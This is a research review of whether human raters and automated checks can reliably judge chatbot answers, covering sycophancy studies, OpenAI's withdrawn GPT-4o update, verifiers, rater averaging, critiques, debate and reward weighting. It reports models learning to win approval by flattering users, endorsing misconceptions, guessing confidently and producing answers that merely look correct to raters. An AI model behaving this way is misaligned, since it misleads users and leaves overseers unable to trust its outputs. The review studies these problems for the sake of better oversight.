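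They prove that if training finds a behaviour that looks best to the raters but is not, and the truly best behaviour does not look equally good to them, the trained behaviour must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that raters choose according to a fixed belief. It therefore identifies an incentive but does not estimate how often real models act on it. In small simulations of the two installation tasks, the trained agent switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted.

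### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also win approval by telling users they are right, which researchers call sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). For example, assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often accepted a user's wrong attribution when asked to analyse the poem.

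To see whether ratings encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowd workers' preferences that Anthropic collected for training. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response workers preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that workers preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Being truthful also made a response more likely to be preferred.

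"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This was partly because the correction was so short, as the reward model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the false response. But on the hardest misconceptions, it still preferred the false response to the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's mistake, so pleasure at being agreed with can't explain their errors.

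Optimizing responses against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated up to 32 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured fell. During reinforcement learning, some kinds rose. In a further test, they picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 responses from a model instructed to endorse misconceptions. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when they used an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

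*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, suggests that much of the preference for agreement is harmless. It separates cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, using an LLM to judge both the users' claims and the responses. The table shows how many percentage points more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

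| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters preferred agreement more strongly when users made valid factual claims than when they made invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters preferred agreement most strongly when users were wrong about moral or personal matters. Those voters were mostly judging answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's workers were asked to imagine that the messages were theirs. Community Alignment sampled people from five countries to study differences in values. These differences between raters may not explain the different results, because the datasets also contain different conversations.

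LLM judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

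### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

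Before release, a small group of users tried the update and liked it. Automated evaluations were also mostly positive, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

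In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can give a thumbs-up to an encouraging reply long before finding out whether the advice was good. The experts could notice a change in manner without waiting for its consequences. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that lay readers gave similar helpfulness scores to replies that differed in how much they endorsed the user's view.

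The case is the best evidence that user ratings can contribute to such a problem in a widely used product. But we can't tell from it how much they contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Its three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, adopts the user's opinions, and flatters users who ask for personal advice. Models trained to imitate example responses already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after later training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2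 percentage points on average.

This is evidence against preference training being the main cause of sycophancy, at least in these models. But larger models trained on preferences had written many of the example responses, so human ratings may have influenced the small models indirectly. In all three models' preference data, the preferred responses were also slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity.

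### Models trained with verifiers

Developers now train many models partly with verifiers, such as software tests. A persuasive explanation cannot change a test result, so raters' mistakes do not affect the reward for whatever the test covers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness instead of apparent correctness, accuracy improved and false approvals rose much less. The reading-comprehension model's arguments became less convincing because the reward did not depend on them.

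A verifier that checks too little causes the same problem. Wen and colleagues' original programming reward was a weak verifier because it ran only the two easiest tests. The programs it rewarded could fail most of the full set of tests and still satisfy human testers, who tended to check the same simple cases.

Verifiers can also reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when training with verifiers teaches a model to make claims it cannot support. Its experiments tested small models on code, school mathematics and an artificial task, so it is unknown whether the results hold for larger models or open-ended questions.

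The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that reinforcement learning designed to reduce sycophancy by rewarding correct outcomes reduced it more than training on example responses did. But when two of the models in Yang and colleagues' study went through a final stage of general training with verifiers, sycophancy rose in five of six comparisons. Most changes were small, but one model's tendency to adopt users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Rewarding a model for solving mathematics problems does not directly train it to disagree with users about politics.

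The effect that Wen and colleagues reported therefore remains a plausible risk for large current models wherever the reward still comes from human approval or a weak test. None of these studies measured how often people approve such a model's wrong answers before and after training with verifiers.

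## Can raters be helped to judge what they now miss?

Raters make two kinds of mistakes, and a remedy for one may not work for the other. Random mistakes differ from rater to rater, as when one person misreads a sentence. Shared mistakes are those most raters make in the same direction, as when they believe a false answer because it sounds confident. These do more harm in training, because a model can learn to produce answers that cause them.

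### Averaging more ratings

An average of several ratings is more reliable than a single rating because random mistakes partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the improvement:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the reliability of their average. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their random mistakes are independent. Chi and colleagues studied replies to people in distress and found that one lay rater's reliability was 0.29 for soothing and 0.08 for endorsing the user's view. The table shows the predicted reliability for larger groups.

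| Raters | Soothing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 46 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Ten raters are enough for a fairly stable score on soothing, but endorsing would take 46 to reach the same level.

A stable score can still be wrong. Suppose that true quality and a shared liking for confident answers are unrelated and affect ratings equally, and that random mistakes add eight times as much variation as either. One rater's scores then have a reliability of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.32 with true quality. With ten raters, the average score has a reliability of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.60. With a thousand, reliability is almost 1, but the correlation can never exceed 0.71, because about half the remaining variation in the average score comes from the raters' shared liking for confident answers.

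A majority vote can catch fewer errors than a single rater would. If each rater has an independent 30% chance of spotting a false statement, a majority of 11 raters will spot it only 8% of the time. But if each rater wrongly flags only 5% of true statements, developers could instead treat a statement as false whenever at least three of the 11 flag it. That rule would catch 69% of false statements and wrongly reject 1.5% of true ones. Hosking and colleagues combined their crowd workers' marks by majority vote, so a lower threshold might have caught more errors. No threshold will help, however, if confident wording makes raters flag false statements no more often than true ones.

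*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how much voting helps raters check facts. In the study, 475 people from Prolific used online research to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual verdicts matched reference labels from more skilled raters 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with five or six ratings per sentence, matched them 80.6% of the time. If every rater had an independent 75% chance of being right about each sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain from voting was less than half as large, which suggests that raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

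### Lay crowds and news headlines

Averaging worked better in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), which used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected as possibly misleading, widely shared, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay raters, Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw only the headline and opening lines and took about 36 seconds per article. The researchers averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

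The average rating of 22 lay people who saw the publisher's name correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. The ratings of two individual fact-checkers correlated at only 0.62 with each other, so the researchers conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match fact-checkers.

This comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, because the first correlation is between two averages and the second is between individuals. A fourth fact-checker similar to the other three would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. When Allen and colleagues had four professional journalists check the same articles, the journalists' average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers'. The crowd was therefore somewhat worse than a professional, but still impressive given that ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article. A crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than one that was not true 86% of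 the time, although individual raters often misjudged headlines.

Headlines may be easier to judge than a chatbot's answers. A headline usually makes one main claim, and most of those in the study were implausible. An answer may make ten claims, and the false one may be a slightly wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Using a politically balanced group of raters also lets their biases cancel out, since Democrats and Republicans tend to doubt different stories. But no equally large group of raters distrusts confident prose to offset those who trust it.

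Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* points out that news is in one way harder for crowds to judge than the weight of an ox, the classic example of crowd wisdom. Nobody is trying to mislead the people guessing the weight, whereas people who write false stories try to make them believable. Judging a chatbot trained on ratings is more like judging false stories, because training favours whatever convinces raters.

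### Sources and explanations

Citations can let raters judge whether a claim is supported when they cannot judge whether it is true. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers. Raters judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, without having to find out whether it was true, and then chose the better of two answers. Marking the answers claim by claim was usually optional. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. The researchers did not test the same raters without references, so we cannot tell from this figure how much the references helped.

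A claim can also be false even when the quoted source supports it. When asked whether wishing for something makes it happen, the model quoted an unreliable source and answered that "the power of thought" can make wishes come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages models to select references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters can check whether a passage supports a claim, but they rarely know what the model left out. The check also works only if they read the passage, and many users seem to reward citations without opening them.

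The form of the evidence affects how carefully people check. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people from Prolific judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, for example giving the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an LLM's explanation of why the answer was correct.

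| Measure | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The estimates follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups treated wrong answers very differently. People who saw explanations accepted almost every answer, which was right for the 70% that were correct. If half of the answers had been wrong, these people would have judged about 69% of them correctly, compared with 82% for people who saw passages. The explanation group was just as confident as the other groups, so asking raters how sure they were would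 not have revealed the problem.

The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the LLM was prompted to justify every answer, right or wrong, though its explanations sometimes contradicted wrong ones anyway. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer. When an answer required combining several parts of an article, people with the full text did slightly better than people with passages, though this difference could be due to chance.

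Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with an AI fact-checker designed to give correct verdicts. They tested nine kinds of help on 280 sentences that the AI had judged with low confidence and only 60.5% accuracy. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 85% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did worse than unaided raters on sentences it had judged incorrectly.

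Giving raters evidence lets them correct a mistake they share, but giving them a verdict can lead them all to make a new one. Choosing between the two is difficult because raters find it hard to ignore a verdict that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges and describes how hard it is to help people who can see the output of an AI they know is mostly correct.

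It may be better to use the AI's verdicts to decide which sentences people need to check. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had evidence. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone.

### Critiques

Critiques point out possible flaws, which helps raters most when a flaw is hard to notice but easy to confirm. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir2". Many people would miss this flaw but understand it once someone explained it.

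OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. It caught substantially more planted bugs than the company's contractors did. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review, so they were not ordinary raters. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred reviews written with CriticGPT's help to unaided reviews 60.4% of the time. The assisted reviews covered more of the serious problems but also contained more invented bugs and quibbles.

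The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training responses that a contractor had called "flawless". Most of these did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it seriously lowered the response's quality. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only responses that the critic had objected to. Some contractors may also have believed a false objection.

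In the most direct test of accuracy, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed its tests, and they could not run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs either, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution.

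In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI report that the company was starting to build similar critics into its rating process. They warn that critics can introduce new, consistent biases while removing some human ones. If every rater reads critiques by the same model, they may all overlook what it misses, and averaging their ratings will not fix that.

### Debate

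In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that debates helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results since then as mixed. When the debaters have no hidden text to quote from, judges who see a debate do not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

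Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct misconceptions. Their 507 participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about it, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which might be the false one.

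| Kind of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People who read a debate ended up only a little above the 50% that guessing would give. They also started lower than the group with a single adviser, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The results are still promising because debate seems to have reduced an error that participants shared, and voting could then remove some of their random errors. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve the results further.

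Debate did not help in the study by Jain and colleagues, who showed raters one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters' accuracy did not change much whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored both arguments. The two arguments appeared side by side and did not respond to each other, while Carro and colleagues' debates had three rounds.

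Critiques and debates can help ordinary raters spot reasoning errors, contradictions and missed instructions, because raters can confirm such flaws by reading. They help less with a disputed drug interaction. If each side cites a different study, a rater without medical training may again choose the side that sounds more confident.

### More time, smaller units and permission not to answer

Extra time should help raters who could find the answer but have to rush. Wen and colleagues' raters, for example, had too little time to read each passage in full. Extra time helps less when raters lack the necessary knowledge. GPQA's non-experts did poorly even with half an hour per question, and OpenAI's contractors missed some bugs because they did not know the relevant Python libraries.

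None of these studies varied time on its own. Jain and colleagues came closest by repeating their experiment once the raters had more practice. Individual raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and they took about twice as long per sentence as in the first round. Practice and time probably both contributed to the gain, but less careful raters may also have dropped out. With these better raters, showing evidence no longer helped on the sentences the AI was unsure about, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

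Smaller units make it clearer what a rater has to check. Physicians agreed more closely about correctness when they rated single sentences, and Jain and colleagues chose sentences partly because reliable reference labels were easier to establish for them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helps people check requests for a court to rule against a defendant who has not responded, using a checklist of separate requirements. With the assistant, reviewers caught no smaller a share of the problems than without it on six of seven requirements, and the share of their objections that were correct did not fall on any requirement. The assistant and the checklist were tested together, so the result does not show what the checklist would achieve alone.

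Checking an answer sentence by sentence is slow. Raters in the first round of Jain and colleagues' study took about 2.4 minutes per sentence, and at that pace one rater would need 24 minutes for a ten-sentence answer. To judge completeness, raters also need to see the whole answer and preferably a list of what it should contain.

Finally, developers can let raters say that they cannot judge. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 40 pairs they can tell which answer is more accurate, and in the other 60 they pick the more confident one. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the more accurate answer will win about 70 comparisons and the more confident one about 80, so a reward model trained on these choices will learn to favor confidence more than accuracy. If raters skip the 60 pairs they cannot judge, the more accurate answer will win all 40 remaining comparisons.

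Real raters are less aware of their limits. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. When their confidence was at least 75 out of 100, they were right 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were still wrong. Jain and colleagues let raters answer "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a mistake, so their study does not show whether the option helps. It is least useful against misconceptions, because someone who is sure that Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons has no reason to choose it.

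## How should training weight dimensions that raters cannot check?

Giving less weight to dimensions that raters judge poorly makes sense when their mistakes are random, but not when they tend to make the same mistakes. If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, a smaller weight on accuracy still rewards confidence. Giving accuracy no weight can be worse, because training may then reduce accuracy to improve whatever the reward does include. Developers should keep accuracy in the reward and, where they can, base it on something more reliable than raters' impressions.

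### Shrinking noisy scores

In the 1920s, the statistician Truman Kelley published a formula for estimating a person's true score from an unreliable test. It works equally well for ratings of responses:

estimated true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

Suppose a response scores 2 points above average. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the best estimate is that the response is really 1.6 points above average. If their reliability is 0.3, the estimate is only 0.6, because more of the high score is probably rating error.

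Shrinking every score on one dimension toward the average by the same factor doesn't change the order of responses on that dimension, but it can change their order when developers add dimensions together. Suppose clarity and correctness matter equally, and developers multiply each score's distance from the average by the dimension's reliability, which is 0.8 for clarity and 0.3 for correctness. Answer A is 2 points above average on correctness and average on clarity, while answer B is 1 point above average on clarity and average on correctness. A leads by 2 to 1 before shrinking, but B leads by 0.8 to 0.6 afterwards.

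Shrinking scores toward the average also matters when some responses have more ratings than others. In the study by Chi and colleagues, soothing scores have a reliability of 0.29 when they come from one lay rater and about 0.80 when they are the average of ten. A score 2 points above average should therefore count as 0.58 points above average if it comes from one rater and 1.6 if it is the average of ten.

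A reward model trained on comparisons already does some of this shrinking when raters make random errors. If raters choose a correct answer over a false one 95% of the time, the model learns a score gap of about 2.9 between the two. If random errors reverse 30% of those choices, raters pick the correct answer only 68% of the time and the gap falls to about 0.75. Developers who also shrink the scores by hand may discount the same noise twice.

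Kelley's formula corrects only for random error. If all raters prefer confident answers, that shared bias makes their ratings look more reliable, so the formula shrinks them less.

### Correcting a shared bias

Suppose that raters' scores for correctness follow this rule, where true correctness and assertiveness are each either 0 or 1:

rating = 0.3 × true correctness + 0.6 × assertiveness

| Answer | Rating | Rating at half weight | Rating minus 0.6 × assertiveness |
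|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and assertive | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| False and assertive | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Correct and hesitant | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| False and hesitant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the weight leaves the false, assertive answer ahead of the correct, hesitant one. It makes the mistake easier for other dimensions to outweigh, but also halves the reward for being correct. Subtracting the effect of assertiveness puts both correct answers ahead.

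To correct ratings for assertiveness, developers need to know how much it raises the rating of equally correct answers. Comparing average ratings for assertive and hesitant answers can overstate this effect, because assertive answers may be correct more often. Suppose correctness adds 0.3 to a rating and assertiveness adds 0.6, and 80% of assertive answers are correct, compared with 40% of hesitant ones. The average ratings then differ by 0.72, of which 0.12 comes from correctness. Subtracting 0.72 from the ratings of assertive answers would leave a correct, assertive answer with 0.18 and a correct, hesitant one with 0.3, which penalizes justified confidence. Adjusting for length carries the same risk, since longer answers often contain more useful information. Developers can avoid the problem by estimating the effect on answers whose correctness they know, or on pairs that differ only in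 style.

No adjustment can recover information that the ratings never contained. If true correctness had a weight of 0 in the rule instead of 0.3, subtracting the effect of assertiveness would leave all four answers with the same score.

The rule also assumes that an assertive tone raises ratings equally for true and false answers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers missed most of the errors because of the assertive tone, and subtracting a fixed amount from the ratings would not restore the difference between true and false answers.

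### Leaving a dimension out

Suppose training can divide 10 units of effort between facts (f) and polish (p), and the true value of the result is √f + √p. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If the reward is w√f + √p, where w is the weight on facts, it is highest when f/p = w².

| Weight on facts | Effort on facts | Effort on polish | True value |
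|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Halving the weight on facts reduces the value by 5%, but removing it reduces the value by 29%. Even a weight that is much too low is far better than none, provided the measure responds to facts. The example exaggerates the conflict if the same training improves both dimensions, as it might when a model learns to organize its reasoning.

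Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several attributes, the reward covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. That may be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad. But under further assumptions, roughly that each attribute brings diminishing returns, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

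The damage may come only after an initial improvement. In one of their examples, a content recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality but not for diversity or community well-being, and the true value rises at first and then falls. The same can happen with facts and polish. Suppose a model starts with 5 units of effort on facts, 2 on polish and 3 unused, for a value of 3.65. Training on polish alone can first use the spare effort, which raises the value to 4.47. After that, it can improve polish only by taking effort from facts, and the value falls towards 3.16.

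### Training less hard on what raters can judge

Employers face a similar problem when they set pay, and they often pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of an employee's work well. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains that rewarding the measured part can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creativity, which the tests don't measure. A school may therefore do better with a weaker incentive for test scores, even if the scores are accurate.

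The equivalent for a chatbot is to train less hard on clarity and tone when the reward measures accuracy badly. If a model starts with 5 units on facts and 5 on polish, and light training moves one unit from facts to polish, the value falls only from 4.47 to 4.45. The analogy is loose because a teacher on a fixed wage may still care about curiosity, whereas a model's accuracy stays the same until training changes it.

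Halving every weight may not make training any gentler. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It generates a group of responses to each prompt and calculates how strongly to encourage or discourage each one:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

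Halving all the rewards also halves their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. To train less hard, developers have to stop earlier, take smaller steps or increase the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences. Suppose a group consists of two responses that both pass a fact check, with polish scores of 0.50 and 0.52. Their advantages are as far apart as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A small weight on polish can therefore have a large effect whenever all the responses in a group pass the fact check or all fail it.

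### Adding checks to a preference score

Developers have to choose who or what judges a response and how to combine the judgments. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) treats these as separate problems, since reliable judgments can still make a poor reward if developers combine them badly.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, tested a simple combination:

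reward = λ × preference score + w₁ × factual check + w₂ × instruction check

All three weights, including λ, equal 1. An LLM first decides which checks a prompt needs. For the factual check, it finds the claims on which two responses differ, gathers evidence about them and scores each response. For the instruction check, it writes a short program that tests requirements such as a maximum length.

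The table shows how often the better of two responses got the higher reward, where guessing would give 50%. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

| Test | Preference score alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 76.7% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 34.6% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge questions | 51.9% | 68.2% |
| Exact instructions, hard | 59.5% | 78.0% |

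By default, the factual check took its "evidence" from the LLM's own memory, so it was not a true verifier. Adding a search engine made the results slightly worse, perhaps because it returned irrelevant pages. The gain seems to have come from asking the LLM about specific claims. When Peng and colleagues replaced the factual check with a single score from the same LLM, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

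They then used the rewards to choose good and bad responses for training a small model. They ran the checks for this experiment on small open models.

| Benchmark | Before training | Preference score alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |

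Training on the preference score alone made the model better at following instructions but worse at trivia, as one would expect if the reward gives too little weight to facts. Adding the checks prevented the loss on trivia. The trivia differences are only a few points on one model, but they are direct evidence that checks can protect accuracy.

A factual check and a preference score can have equal weights but unequal influence on a response's total score. Suppose the check gives each response 0 or 1, and one response passes while another fails. The response that passes will get the higher total if their preference scores differ by 0.2, but the response with the higher preference score will get it if they differ by 5. Developers should therefore compare how widely the two scores vary before choosing the weights.

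### Rubrics and code checks

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

Before training, OpenAI's GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another LLM writes programs to check exact requirements. During training, an LLM judge marks each rubric item as met, partly met or not met, and separately gives the response an overall score. The code score is the share of the programs' checks that the response passes. The weight on the overall score, α, falls over training. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

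They trained the same model with different versions of the reward and kept everything else the same. For comparison, they also used Skywork, an existing reward model.

| Reward | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
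| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The Skywork reward model improved writing by 8 points but did not help with following exact instructions. Code checks helped most with following those instructions, which is what they measure.

These results provide little evidence about judging factual accuracy. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their code checks can't verify factual claims. In a separate test of choosing the more accurate response, adding code to the rubric and overall score changed accuracy from 79.7% to 79.5%. The rubric alone did worse than the overall score alone (69.4% versus 76.8%). A rubric written only from the prompt can require a date, but the judge still has to determine whether the date is right. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which medical models trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored lower on HealthBench than models trained with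 rubrics written with them (32.0 versus 35.9).

A sum also lets good qualities make up for serious faults. With α at 1, a response that fails its only code check but is otherwise perfect scores 0.67, the same as one that passes the check and earns half marks on the rubric and overall score. For unacceptable faults, such as a dangerous dose, developers could give no reward unless the response passes the check. But a false alarm would then leave a good response with no reward.

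### Weighting raters and using experts

Developers can also give some raters more weight than others. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether ratings reflect genuine preferences, recommends excluding or downweighting ratings that show no stable opinion. One sign is that a rater gives very different scores to the same routine greeting. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore matters, but these changes don't show which verdicts were right.

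Consistent raters can also be consistently wrong, and weighting raters by their agreement with others can penalize the one person who knows the answer.

For factual questions, it makes more sense to weight raters by their accuracy on test questions with known answers. If raters judge yes-or-no questions independently and each is right with probability p, the best weight for each is ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater would outvote five 60% raters. This works only if the test questions resemble the real ones, since a rater who knows geography may know nothing about tax.

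It would be natural for experts to judge correctness and ordinary raters to judge clarity, but none of these training experiments tested that division. Experts are too expensive to check every response, but they could check a sample to measure the crowd's bias. In the example with assertiveness, expert verdicts on a few hundred answers would show that the crowd gives false, assertive answers 0.6 on average and correct, hesitant ones 0.3. Developers could then correct the ratings of the remaining answers. They would have to repeat the expert check during training, because the model might learn to use another cue, such as irrelevant citations.

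### How much error can training tolerate?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that verifiers do not need to be very accurate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and deliberately inverted some of the test results. With no results inverted, their main model averaged 89.0 points out of 100. Inverting up to 20% of the results lowered the score by less than 1 point, though the true loss at 20% could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points. Inverting 30% lowered the score by 2 points, and inverting 40% lowered it substantially.

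These errors were random, did not depend on what the program looked like, and were drawn afresh each time a problem came up in training. In this experiment, the researchers inverted the results for all responses to a prompt at once with probability p. Training on inverted results pushed the model in exactly the wrong direction, so the average push had 1 − 2p of its normal strength, or 60% when p was 20%. Raters who always fall for a confident tone make systematic errors instead, and the researchers say their experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

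Another experiment replaced the tests with LLMs that predicted whether each program would pass. The model's best score was 0.871 with a larger LLM as judge and 0.704 with a smaller one, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each LLM-judge result comes from a single training run.

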